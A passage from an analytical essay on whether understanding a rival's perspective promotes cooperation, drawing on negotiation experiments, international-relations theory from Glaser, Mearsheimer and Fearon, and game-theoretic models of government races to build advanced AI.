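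Perspective-taking raised the pair's total by 1,189 points compared with the control group. The recruiter gained 705 of these and the candidate 484, so the recruiter's share of the total hardly changed (from 50 to 51 per cent). Recruiters who imagined the candidate's feelings also raised the pair's total, but the candidate gained more than the whole increase, leaving the recruiter with a lower score and 43 per cent of the total. That fall in the recruiter's score was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in total between the perspective-taking and empathy groups. But there is firm evidence that thinking about the other side's interests produced better results than thinking only about one's own.

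Strategists can cite these figures because even a recruiter who cared only about his own score would have wanted to take the candidate's perspective. But he can use what he learns in two ways. If he learns that the candidate cares most about the bonus, he can offer it in exchange for shorter holidays, which leaves both better off. He can also withhold it until the candidate accepts a lower salary, in which case every point he gains on salary comes out of the candidate's score. Likewise, an American negotiator who learns that Russian generals fear a disarming first strike might offer to limit missile interceptors in return for something the United States values more. Or she might conclude that threatening to add interceptors would win a larger concession.

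The experiments favoured the first use. The researchers had built shared gains into both games and made deals final, so nobody could cheat. Rivals negotiating over weapons have to find out whether any shared gain exists, and then worry about whether the other side will honour the agreement. Galinsky and colleagues nonetheless suggest that the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis looks like the "predictable outcome" of effective perspective-taking. Classroom negotiations over a petrol station cannot support that claim, and McNamara, who took part in the US deliberations, attributed much of the outcome to luck.

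### Why competition makes rivals harder to read

Abbe became more cautious about perspective-taking. Her August 2026 monograph describes a "perspective paradox", in which competition makes it more important to read a rival accurately but also triggers biases that make this harder. Negotiators who assume that one side can gain only at the other's expense ask fewer questions about the other side's interests, and then overestimate how well they understand those interests. Officials who are threatened, rushed or tired tend to fall back on quick, automatic judgements. When they do try to imagine the rival's view, they may focus on how the rival could exploit them, trust it less and feel entitled to deceive it. The rival notices the deception and trusts them less in turn.

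Abbe also reports a meta-analysis of perspective-taking in situations that mix cooperation and competition. It found that perspective-taking generally helped the person who did it, but benefited both sides only when they saw the task as collaborative. This makes the joint gains in the 2008 experiments look less dependable. It also suggests that governments would get the least mutual benefit from perspective-taking in the relationships where they most need it.

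Misreading an enemy can hurt a government even after it has won a war. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American-led occupation authority assumed that senior members of the Baath Party were true believers loyal to Saddam Hussein, and purged them. Abbe thinks the purge made Iraq much harder to stabilize, and that Americans could make the same mistake about Chinese soldiers, some of whom may join the Communist Party mainly to advance their careers.

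Abbe's remedy is to supplement imagination with perspective-seeking, and sometimes to share one's own view. In 2020 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, because he believed the Chinese government feared an imminent American attack. Abbe thinks the call may have helped avert a crisis, though her account of Chinese fears is based on Milley's own testimony.

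Most of Abbe's recommendations concern training and routine. She wants the army to bring back a course at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to think like an adversary and ran until 2020. In one of its exercises, officers write down how we see ourselves, how we see them, how they see us and how they see themselves. The answers may reveal a mirror image like the one Bronfenbrenner found. Abbe would also recruit more people who grew up with two cultures, expand language training and study abroad, and have commanders slow decisions down where they can. She wants planners to imagine in advance that an operation has failed and work out why. When a rival does something alarming, she wants them to ask what would follow if the rival had no hostile intent. She cites the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The United States attributed it to outdated maps, but Chinese leaders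 could not believe it was an accident. A hostile explanation may still fit best, but she wants officials to consider the others first.

It is hard to know how much this would help. In 2023 Abbe acknowledged that psychologists lack good measures of perspective-taking ability. The usual questionnaires measure how motivated people are to consider other views much better than they measure whether people understand those views correctly. Where anyone evaluated earlier military culture programmes at all, they tended to count how many people attended. An officer could finish such a course more confident about what China wants but no more accurate.

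### Does understanding change what a government wants?

White, Booth and Wheeler would welcome nearly everything on Abbe's list. The two views seem to differ partly in how much attention they give to a government's own part in the quarrel. The American Conservative's *How Strategic Empathy Makes for Wiser Foreign Policy* accuses McMaster of denying that American actions affect how other states behave. Seibt, a US Army officer, makes the complaint more mildly in *Beyond Strategic Empathy*. He argues that empathy is of limited use if it only helps Americans describe an enemy's intentions, and that it should show them how their own actions influence others' choices.

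However, a government that cares only about its own position needs this knowledge too. Seibt gives the example of Russia before the Crimean War. He regards Russia as a satisfied power with no concrete designs on the Turkish straits. When it occupied the Danube principalities in 1853, it was following what he describes as accepted European practice, and it did not understand how the occupation looked to Britain and the Ottoman Empire. In the war that followed, Russia lost its Black Sea fleet and was defeated on its own soil. Bidgood and colleagues likewise tell analysts not to assume that an adversary will see American policies as unthreatening, and call their method "agnostic" about whether the results should serve coercion, cooperation or both.

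The main disagreement is about what happens once an official understands the rival correctly. If Baker is right that empathy can change what leaders take their own interests to be, governments that understand each other better should, on the whole, become less hostile. Abbe and McMaster take the government's interests as given. On their view, better understanding makes a government more effective at whatever it was already trying to do, including keeping the Russian general frightened, if that was its aim.

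## The view that incentives and enforceable commitments decide

White and McMaster have different reasons for wanting to understand a rival, but both expect a government to do better if it does. On a third view, understanding matters much less than they suppose, and whether rivals cooperate depends on whether each gains from it and can rely on the other's promises. The case for this view draws on three American political scientists who disagree about much else. Charles Glaser points out that some states really are aggressive, and that a government that recognizes this should deter them. John Mearsheimer argues that no government can be sure what another intends. James Fearon showed how two governments could understand each other perfectly and still go to war.

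### Greedy and insecure states

Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, calls a state greedy if it wants to change the status quo for reasons other than safety, such as national glory, ideology or a ruler's ambition. An insecure state may also build up its army, seize a buffer zone or even conquer a neighbour, but it does so out of fear. The deterrence model describes greedy states, and the spiral model describes insecure ones.

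The standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to strengthen one's forces, show resolve and try to weaken the state economically and politically. With an insecure state, Glaser prefers defensive strategies, unilateral restraint and agreements that limit offensive forces. In the later Cold War, for example, both superpowers put several warheads on each missile, hoping to become safer. This made American land-based missiles more vulnerable and worsened relations. Glaser thinks both countries would have been more secure if neither had done it.

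He gives no simple test for telling the two kinds of state apart. In effect, he advises working out how much of the rival's behaviour fear could explain before attributing the rest to greed. How much fear could explain depends on whether geography and weapons favour the attacker, and on whether one's own forces look larger to the rival than defence requires. When the Obama administration moved more forces to East Asia, China believed the United States already had enough there for its stated purposes, and took the move as hostile. An American official who overlooked this would be too quick to attribute China's response to greed.

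A cleaner test, in principle, would be to make a state certain that its neighbours wanted only security and see whether it still pressed for more, as a greedy state would. Nobody can give a real government that certainty, but an observer can ask whether its ambitions are older than the threat it complains of. Glaser describes a reading of the war in Ukraine in which Russia had designs on Ukraine well before NATO moved towards admitting it, and the prospect of NATO expansion then made Russia feel less safe as well. On that reading Russia is both greedy and insecure, as Glaser thinks America's main rivals probably are today.

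Such mixed states are the hardest to deal with. Restraint may tempt them, while a stronger deterrent may frighten them and so make them harder to deter. If Russia is one, Glaser concludes, the West probably never had a good way to prevent the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Giving up NATO expansion might only have delayed it, and admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure. Raising the possibility of membership without granting it may have frightened Russia without deterring it. So a government can understand its rival accurately and still find no policy that leads to cooperation.

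However, under this argument, a government still has to understand a rival well enough to know which kind it faces. Assuming that every rival is greedy is also a judgement, and often a poorly supported one. Ashford (2021), in *Revisionist states are the cause of great-power competition*, examines the American assumption that aggressive states make a stable balance among several great powers impossible. She finds remarkably little evidence for it and regards China's intentions as an open question.

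### Why states plan for the worst

A 2012 profile from CNAS, a research institute in Washington, describes Mearsheimer teaching graduate students that the leaders of one great power can never know what the leaders of another are thinking. According to E-International Relations, his theory also assumes that no authority stands above states to protect them, that all great powers can attack one another, and that each wants to survive. He concludes that a prudent state plans for the worst.

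The theory depends on this uncertainty. Kenneth Waltz, whose work Mearsheimer builds on, held that the lack of a higher authority and the wish to survive were enough to make states compete for security. In an interview in *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer says that Waltz was wrong, and that states compete in this way only if they also cannot be certain of each other's intentions. This is a concession to White, because if governments could read each other reliably, Mearsheimer's theory would give them no reason to compete in this way. He and White still disagree about whether governments can read each other that well.

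*The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato, 2015) reviews the ways a government might learn what a rival intends and rejects them all. A policy brief based on the article, International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, summarizes his reasons. Only a handful of people know of plans to use force, and they can lie about them even in a democracy. Knowing a rival's goals does not reveal its plans, because a state that wants only security may intend to get it by eliminating its rivals. (This complicates Glaser's distinction between insecure and greedy states, since the two may be equally dangerous.) Weapons are also a poor guide to intentions, because offensive and defensive ones are hard to tell apart, as governments found at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. Deep cuts in arms would be more convincing, but great powers rarely make them because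 they might leave themselves vulnerable.

States also have reasons to mislead. An aggressor may pretend to be peaceful so that its victims relax, and a peaceful state may act tough to discourage aggressors. A government can try to prove its sincerity by making a sacrifice, but the other side may not be convinced. Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, ran three experiments in which players could pay to show their resolve to fight. Players with strong resolve were more likely to pay, but their opponents did not give way as those players expected. The experiments were about threats, and reassurance might work better.

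Even if a government understands an adversary's intentions correctly, a new leader, a shift in power or a new technology could later change them. Iranian negotiators could have judged Obama's officials correctly and still not foreseen Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear deal.

Rosato concludes that intense competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China continues to rise. *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2016), by Glaser, Andrew Kydd and two other scholars, responds to his article. Glaser's work on the security dilemma already offers one answer, that restraint and cooperation can be a state's best options when defence is easier than attack. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty essentially banned the missile defences that could have stopped a retaliatory strike. As long as each superpower could retaliate, it could tolerate being wrong about the other's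 intentions. The confidence a government needs before it cooperates depends on what it would lose by being mistaken.

In a later book, Rosato argues that the United States and the Soviet Union mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage even at the end of the Cold War. If so, they wound down their rivalry without trust. That supports the view that incentives matter more than understanding, but it also suggests that uncertainty does not force rivals to compete.

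### When both sides understand each other

Fearon's argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) does not depend on anyone being aggressive or uncertain. War harms both sides, so both would be better off agreeing to its likely outcome beforehand than fighting. Fearon asks what stops rational leaders from making such a deal, and finds two convincing answers.

One is private information. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that the other side does not, and they have reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japanese leaders knew much better than the Russians how well their army could fight. Telling the Russians would not have helped, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. In a simple model of bargaining, Fearon shows that letting one side announce how costly it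 would find a war changes neither the other side's demands nor the risk of fighting. A government that would find war very costly would claim otherwise, so its rival ignores the announcement. Asking a rival for its view, as advocates of perspective-seeking recommend, will therefore not always produce a useful answer.

The other answer is the commitment problem. Here Fearon assumes that the two states have no secrets from each other, that their motives never change, and that each knows the other wants to avoid the costs of war. They may still fight if power is shifting between them.

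Suppose an established power and a rising power share a region that yields 100 units of income each decade, and only the next two decades matter. (The numbers are invented, and Fearon's model goes on indefinitely.) The established power has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 30 per cent chance in the second decade. The winner of a war takes all the income from then on, and fighting costs each side 20 units.

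If they fight now, the established power can expect 70 per cent of 200, less 20, which is 120. The rising power can expect 30 per cent of 200, less 20, which is 40. Both would be better off sharing the income 70 to 30 in each decade, which would give them 140 and 60.

But the rising power will not keep to this. In the second decade the established power could expect only 10 from a war (30 per cent of 100, less 20), so it would accept 10 to avoid one, and the rising power would have no reason to keep handing over 70. Even if the rising power gave up the whole 100 in the first decade to compensate in advance, the established power would get only 110 in total.

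| Outcome over both decades | Established power | Rising power |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 120 | 40 |
| Both keep to a 70–30 split | 140 | 60 |
| Established power gets everything now, rising power uses its strength later | 110 | 90 |

The established power therefore attacks, although both sides would have preferred the 70–30 split. It attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once the rising power was stronger, not because it has misjudged its rival or expects its rival to attack later.

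The result depends on how far power shifts and how much war costs. If the established power's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, it could expect 30 in the second decade. Together with 100 in the first, that makes 130, which is more than it could get by fighting. It would also keep the peace if war cost each side 50, because fighting now would bring it only 90 and it could get 100 without fighting. Nuclear war would be so costly that such an attack makes little sense between countries with secure nuclear forces. But the same problem can prevent them from agreeing to restrain an arms race. If a pause in a military programme would let a rival take the lead, the rival cannot easily promise not to exploit that lead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to artificial superintelligence, and claims that commitment problems in particular create a significant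 risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

Fearon finds something like his mechanism in 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's army was growing too strong, and that a stronger Russia would press Austria-Hungary harder in the Balkans. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint to avoid being attacked. But once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to apply more pressure, whatever its earlier motives, because Austria would have had to tolerate it. Fearon thinks this made Germany much more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it alone caused the war.

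In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, because it believed he would use them to press for more. Finland and the Soviet Union went to war. A Finnish leader who fully accepted that Stalin was worried about Leningrad would still have had this reason to refuse. Powell (2006) argues that preventive wars, attacks meant to gain the advantage of striking first, and disputes over strategic assets like these islands all rest on the same basic mechanism.

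The rising power may be willing and able to limit its new strength, or transfer some of it, to avoid being attacked. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was often expected to let its rivals make compensating gains.

### Quek's experiments

Real wars often involve both private information and commitment problems, which makes their effects hard to separate. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, therefore designed laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of each on how often conflict broke out. The commitment problem increased conflict sharply. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference to the frequency of conflict. Quek then compared the laboratory results with Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War and found them consistent.

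This is good evidence that people respond to the commitment problem roughly as Fearon's theory predicts. The result for private information is weaker support for the view that understanding matters little, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and private information might matter more when power is stable. The theory also uses "private information" narrowly, to mean facts such as a state's strength or its willingness to fight. Giving laboratory players such facts is much easier than getting an American official to see why a Russian general fears missile defences.

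### Designing an agreement

Those who value perspective-taking can reply that somebody has to design an enforceable commitment that both sides will sign, which requires knowing what each could accept. In the numerical example, any agreement that reliably gave the established power between 120 and 160 over the two decades would be better for both than war. A negotiator who misjudged how either side rated its chances could easily propose something outside that range, which one side would reject even if it were guaranteed.

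Verification raises the same difficulty. An inspection scheme has to catch cheating without exposing secrets that the inspected government considers vital to its defence, so the other side has to learn which secrets those are. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have made little sense to a negotiator who saw missile shields as purely defensive. A ban on all Iranian enrichment might have been easier to verify than a limit, but Iran would not have signed it.

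Theorists who hold this view still leave room for understanding an adversary to matter. In *Rational Theory of International Politics*, Glaser treats three kinds of variable as shaping a state's strategy: its own motives, its military capabilities, and what it knows about its adversary's motives. Fearon assumes that the two sides in his commitment problem understand each other, so his model can show that understanding is not enough for peace, but not that it is unnecessary.

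Still, negotiators may only need to know what the other side will refuse and what it will trade. They can learn much of this through offers and counter-offers, without imagining themselves in its place. Understanding why the other side signed an agreement is also not enough to make it comply. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the ban on biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, and secretly violated it.

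When power is shifting quickly, understanding a rival better may even do harm. The established power in the example goes to war because it correctly foresees what its rival will do. If it had wrongly believed the promise of a 70–30 split, there would have been no war, and it would have received 70 in the first decade and about 10 in the second.

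## When a better picture of the rival changes the best choice

Reading a rival correctly leads to war in Fearon's example, but in other cases it could keep two rivals from racing. A simple game shows when this could happen. In the game, two governments are each close to building a very powerful AI system. Each can race to finish first or hold back while its researchers work on making the system safe. They choose at the same time, so neither knows the other's choice.

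These are the payoffs to either government, in invented units:

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

This is an assurance game, since each side does best by holding back if the other does. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back brings it 4p on average, and racing brings 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding back is better when 4p > 1 + 2p, which means p > 0.5.

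A government that puts p at 0.3 expects 1.6 from racing and 1.2 from restraint, so it races. If its analysts then talk to the rival's scientists and raise the estimate to 0.7, it expects 2.4 from racing and 2.8 from restraint, so it holds back. The rival's aims and the rewards have not changed. This is the case that White, Booth and Wheeler have in mind. However, correcting the estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 would not change the government's choice, and a government that had held back only because it overestimated p would start racing once it corrected its estimate.

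If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing now brings 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, while restraint still brings 4p. Racing is ahead by exactly 1 for every value of p, so the government has no reason to hold back, whatever it believes the rival will do.

### How much is winning worth?

So much depends on whether winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that advocates of racing overrate the value of winning. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) The advocates expect the winner to be able to dominate everyone else, but the loser might steal the winner's model, or sabotage or bomb its data centres, and the winner might lose control of its own systems.

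Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. If both sides race, each gets 1, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only because the two choices tie against a rival that holds back. Racing is still better against a rival that races, so a government with any doubt about its rival should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, but the order alone gives this result. Trust can make restraint the better choice only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint.

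Their stronger argument is that p may depend on what the government itself does. By racing, it may convince its rival that racing is necessary. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a payoff of 5 for racing alone, suppose the rival holds back with probability q if the government does and with probability r if the government races. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4q and racing has one of 1 + 4r, so restraint is better if q is more than 0.25 above r. This requires the rival to see the government's restraint before it decides, and to want to reciprocate. A rival with the same payoffs would not want to if it had to choose only once. It might if both sides expected to face the same choice again and it would lose the government's restraint later by racing now.

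### A catastrophe that would harm both sides

So far, racing has been wasteful but not dangerous. Suppose it can also cause a catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, which would cost each side L. The probability is 0.1 if both race, 0.05 if only one does, and zero if neither does. Restraint now brings

4p − 0.05L(1 − p)

and racing, in the assurance game, brings

1 + 2p − 0.05Lp − 0.1L(1 − p).

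Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2p + 0.05L − 1, so restraint wins when 2p + 0.05L exceeds 1. The catastrophe adds only the term 0.05L because a government that races raises the risk by five percentage points whatever its rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing was always ahead by 1, so restraint wins only if 0.05L exceeds 1, or L exceeds 20, however the rival is likely to behave.

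| Cost of the catastrophe to each side | Assurance game: restraint is better if | Prisoner's dilemma: restraint is better if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p is above 0.5 | never |
| 10 | p is above 0.25 | never |
| 30 | always | always |

When L is 10, a government in the assurance game can hold back even if it thinks its rival is twice as likely to race as not. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government that revises L from 10 to 30 should stop racing even if it is certain that its rival will continue. It would still resent being left behind, but its expected payoff would be −1.5 if it held back and −2 if it raced.

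The result for the prisoner's dilemma depends on each racer adding the same amount of danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that once a rival is racing, most of the danger exists anyway. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.09 when one side races and 0.1 when both do, and the loss from catastrophe (L) is 20, racing alone yields 3.2, which is worse than mutual restraint. A government facing a racing rival still does better to race (−1) than to hold back (−1.8). These payoffs make an assurance game, in which restraint is better when the probability that the rival holds back (p) exceeds 0.5, so the best choice again depends on what the government believes about its rival.

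People also disagree widely about the probabilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of losing control at 75 per cent over a full-speed takeoff (a period of very rapid AI progress). If that were the risk when both sides raced, and the risk were half as large when only one did, the loss from a catastrophe would have to be only about 2.7 payoff points for restraint to be the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

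A rival may even doubt that slowing down reduces the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the risk of using a model of a given capability, which accumulates every month, from the risk of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in capability. Delay exposes people to existing models for longer, but it also gives safety researchers more time to reduce both risks. It reduces the overall risk only if the extra research time matters more than the longer exposure. A government that expected the opposite might refuse to slow down even if it was not hostile and took the danger seriously.

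A government therefore has reason to find out what its rival believes about L. Suppose a government thinks the catastrophe is imaginary. It is in the assurance game, puts p at 0.3 and plans to race. It then learns that its rival, whose payoffs are the same, believes L is 25. A rival with that belief will hold back whatever it expects others to do, so p should be close to 1. The sceptical government then does best to hold back too, even though it still thinks the catastrophe is imaginary.

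In the prisoner's dilemma, the same discovery would encourage the sceptic to race and get a payoff of 5. The frightened side would gain nothing by being understood, and would have to persuade the sceptic that the danger was real. But any government in this position benefits if its rival holds back, so its public warnings are weak evidence, like the announcements in Fearon's model. What it spends on safety or gives up for it would be better evidence.

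### Kydd's model of reassurance

A government usually has to guess whether its rival is in the assurance game or the prisoner's dilemma. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models how two sides in this position can use costly gestures to learn about each other. Each side is either benign, preferring mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, or hostile, preferring exploitation. Each knows its own type but not the other's. Kydd defines trust as one side's estimate of the probability that the other is benign. This differs from p, because a benign rival may still race out of fear.

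The two sides play two rounds, and the first can have lower stakes than the second. Between rounds, each sees what the other did and revises its trust. Cooperating in the first round is risky for benign and hostile sides alike, because either loses if the other side takes advantage. A hostile side that cooperates also gives up its own chance to take advantage. At some level of stakes, a benign side will therefore cooperate and a hostile one will not, which makes cooperation believable evidence of good intentions.

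Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model with payoffs that make this easy to follow. In units of a third of a dollar, a benign player gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 for defecting alone, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. A hostile player instead gets 3 for defecting alone and 2 if both cooperate, with the other payoffs unchanged. First-round payoffs are multiplied by a weight. The table gives each type's expected total over both rounds when trust is one in three and everyone reads a cooperative first move as proof of good intentions.

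| Weight of the first round | Benign, cooperating first | Benign, defecting first | Hostile, cooperating first | Hostile, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.87 | 1.27 | 1.80 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 6.00 |

When the first round matters little, a hostile player also cooperates, because it loses little by doing so and can exploit the other's confidence in the second round. Wheeler worried that this kind of patient deceiver could take advantage of Osgood's plan. When the first round matters a great deal, even a benign player will not risk cooperating. In the middle row, only benign players cooperate, so two of them can recognize each other and cooperate again.

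With these payoffs and trust t below one half, the weight has to lie between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). The second figure is always larger, so a suitable gesture exists at any level of trust above zero. Kydd later wrote that security-seeking states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". That directly contradicts Rosato and Mearsheimer, because a rational government could learn from such a gesture and would not have to assume the worst.

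The range narrows quickly as trust falls, however. It runs from 0.67 to 2 when trust is one in three, but only from 0.2 to 0.25 when trust is one in ten. A government choosing a concession, such as delaying a training run or opening a laboratory to foreign scientists, would have to stay within that range without knowing exactly what the concession was worth to either type of rival. In Kydd's model, a government therefore still has much to gain from perspective-taking. A concession that seems like a sacrifice to the government making it won't reassure the other side if they think a hostile government could have made it just as easily.

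### What happened when people played it

Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University. They paired the players at random, assigned each a benign or hostile type, and told both the chance that the other was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three). They also varied the weight of the first round from 0.2 to 2. Between the first and second rounds, the players guessed each other's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and said how sure they were. Each session repeated the game between 24 and 43 times.

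The players responded in the directions Kydd's model predicts. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest, so cooperation was better evidence that a player was benign when it was riskier. Other players increased their trust accordingly. But benign players were much less willing to cooperate at the highest stakes, and pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

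Benign pairs cooperated in the second round far less often than predicted. All of them should have done so under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of trust pooled, the highest rate of cooperation at any stakes was just over 40 per cent. With trust at two in three, the highest rate was 54 per cent. With trust at one in three, between 60 and 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation after preliminary trials at low trust went badly.

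Some players who failed to cooperate had reason to be wary, because they had seen how often others defected. Yoder and Haynes therefore recalculated which choices would have earned more, given how people actually behaved. When benign players would have earned more by cooperating in the first round, 43 per cent of them defected. In one high-trust condition, cooperating was worth 91 cents on average and defecting 65. The defectors also guessed their partners' type correctly less often, 65 per cent of the time compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a disposition that only some people have, and not the rational response to uncertainty that Mearsheimer takes it to be.

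This gives White some support. Players who wanted the same thing ended up in conflict partly because some of them read the evidence too pessimistically. But Yoder and Haynes told everyone the true odds, so a player who began with low trust was right to have it. The experiment cannot show what happens when a government starts with a mistaken view of its rival and someone corrects it. The players also knew exactly what each type stood to gain, which no government does. Yoder and Haynes accept that experienced policymakers might behave more as the model predicts than students playing for about a dollar a round, but they think the optimists need to show this.

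### When knowing a rival's capabilities adds to the danger

A government also wants to know how close its rival is to finishing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster otherwise.

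A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team does not mind who wins. A large μ means that capability usually decides the race and cutting corners gains little. For two teams, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster:

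| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When both capabilities are known, the leader bases its safety level on the size of its lead. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, just low enough to stop its rival from trying to overtake it, and accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, it can choose 0.8. When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team acts more safely because it will probably win anyway, while a weak one takes more risk. But a weak team can win only if the other is also weak. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are closely matched, which is why knowing both capabilities is more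 dangerous in the last two rows.

Armstrong and colleagues stress that the less the teams know, the safer everyone is. But in their safest case, a team does not know even its own capability. That may describe a young field in which nobody can tell which methods will work, but a government cannot restore that ignorance by keeping secrets. It can only choose between the last two columns, and secrecy is not always the safer choice. In the second row, where enmity is moderate, openness lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent.

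Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace the assumption that the highest score always wins with a measure of how decisive a lead is. In their formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73 per cent when it is 5 and 88 per cent when it is 10. Openness about capabilities leads two states to compete less if they find they are far apart, but to cut corners if they find they are close. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains little even for close rivals, so openness makes the race safer overall. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, openness made the race more dangerous only when decisiveness was above about 6.

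A race may become more decisive as the research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer of what they needed. If AI follows the same course, publishing capabilities could reduce the danger early in the race and increase it near the end.

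Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out like sausages. By 1961, when the Americans learned that their estimates were wrong, they had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that Soviet candour might have prevented a dangerous race. But by their figures, the United States had built over 1,000 by 1965, so learning the correct count was evidently not enough to stop the race.

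### Capability and intention

In both of these models, each side already knows how much it would mind losing. Learning about a rival's capability changes what a team thinks it must do to win, while learning about its intentions could change how much winning matters, because enmity partly reflects a guess about what the rival would do with the technology. If a government found that it had been too pessimistic, its enmity would fall. In the table, a fall from 1 to 0.5 on both sides reduces the risk in every column. If the government found that the rival's plans were worse than it had thought, its enmity and the risk would both rise.

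The effect of each kind of knowledge also depends on the other. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report from related work that a wider performance gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. An intelligence report that a rival has fallen a year behind can therefore be good or bad news, depending on how much that rival fears losing.

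Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a state takes fewer precautions when its rival cares less about a disaster, because it has to keep up with a less careful competitor. They suggest that democracies usually care more than autocracies, but this is an assumption rather than a finding. A government that wrongly believed its rival didn't care about a disaster would take too many risks. Discovering that the rival was worried could make the race safer, even if neither side learned more about the other's progress.

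In practice, a government can seldom learn about a rival's intentions without also learning about its capabilities. An inspector who confirms that a laboratory has paused its work will probably see how far the work had got. But secrecy can also get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements, as Armstrong and colleagues note. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards of being first are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far apart the two are, so they would need a fair idea of each other's progress to know whether it was worth trying.

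## Whether trying to see a rival's view gives an accurate picture

In the AI game, a government stopped racing after its analysts talked to the rival's scientists and raised their estimate of the rival's restraint. That helps only if the new estimate is more accurate. An analyst can imagine a rival's position carefully and form a more detailed picture that is no closer to the truth. Historians can seldom check such a picture against what leaders really wanted, but psychologists can test accuracy by asking people to guess thoughts that others have already reported.

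### Guessing why other people feel threatened

Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, ran a test of this kind on perceptions of threat. She surveyed 839 Americans about either climate change or illegal immigration. Everyone first rated the danger of the issue from 0 to 100. Half then gave their own reasons by rating how relevant nine concerns were to them, including bodily harm, financial loss, lower status for their group and damage to spiritual purity. They also rated how strongly the issue made them feel each of ten emotions. The other half answered the same questions as they thought people worried about the issue would.

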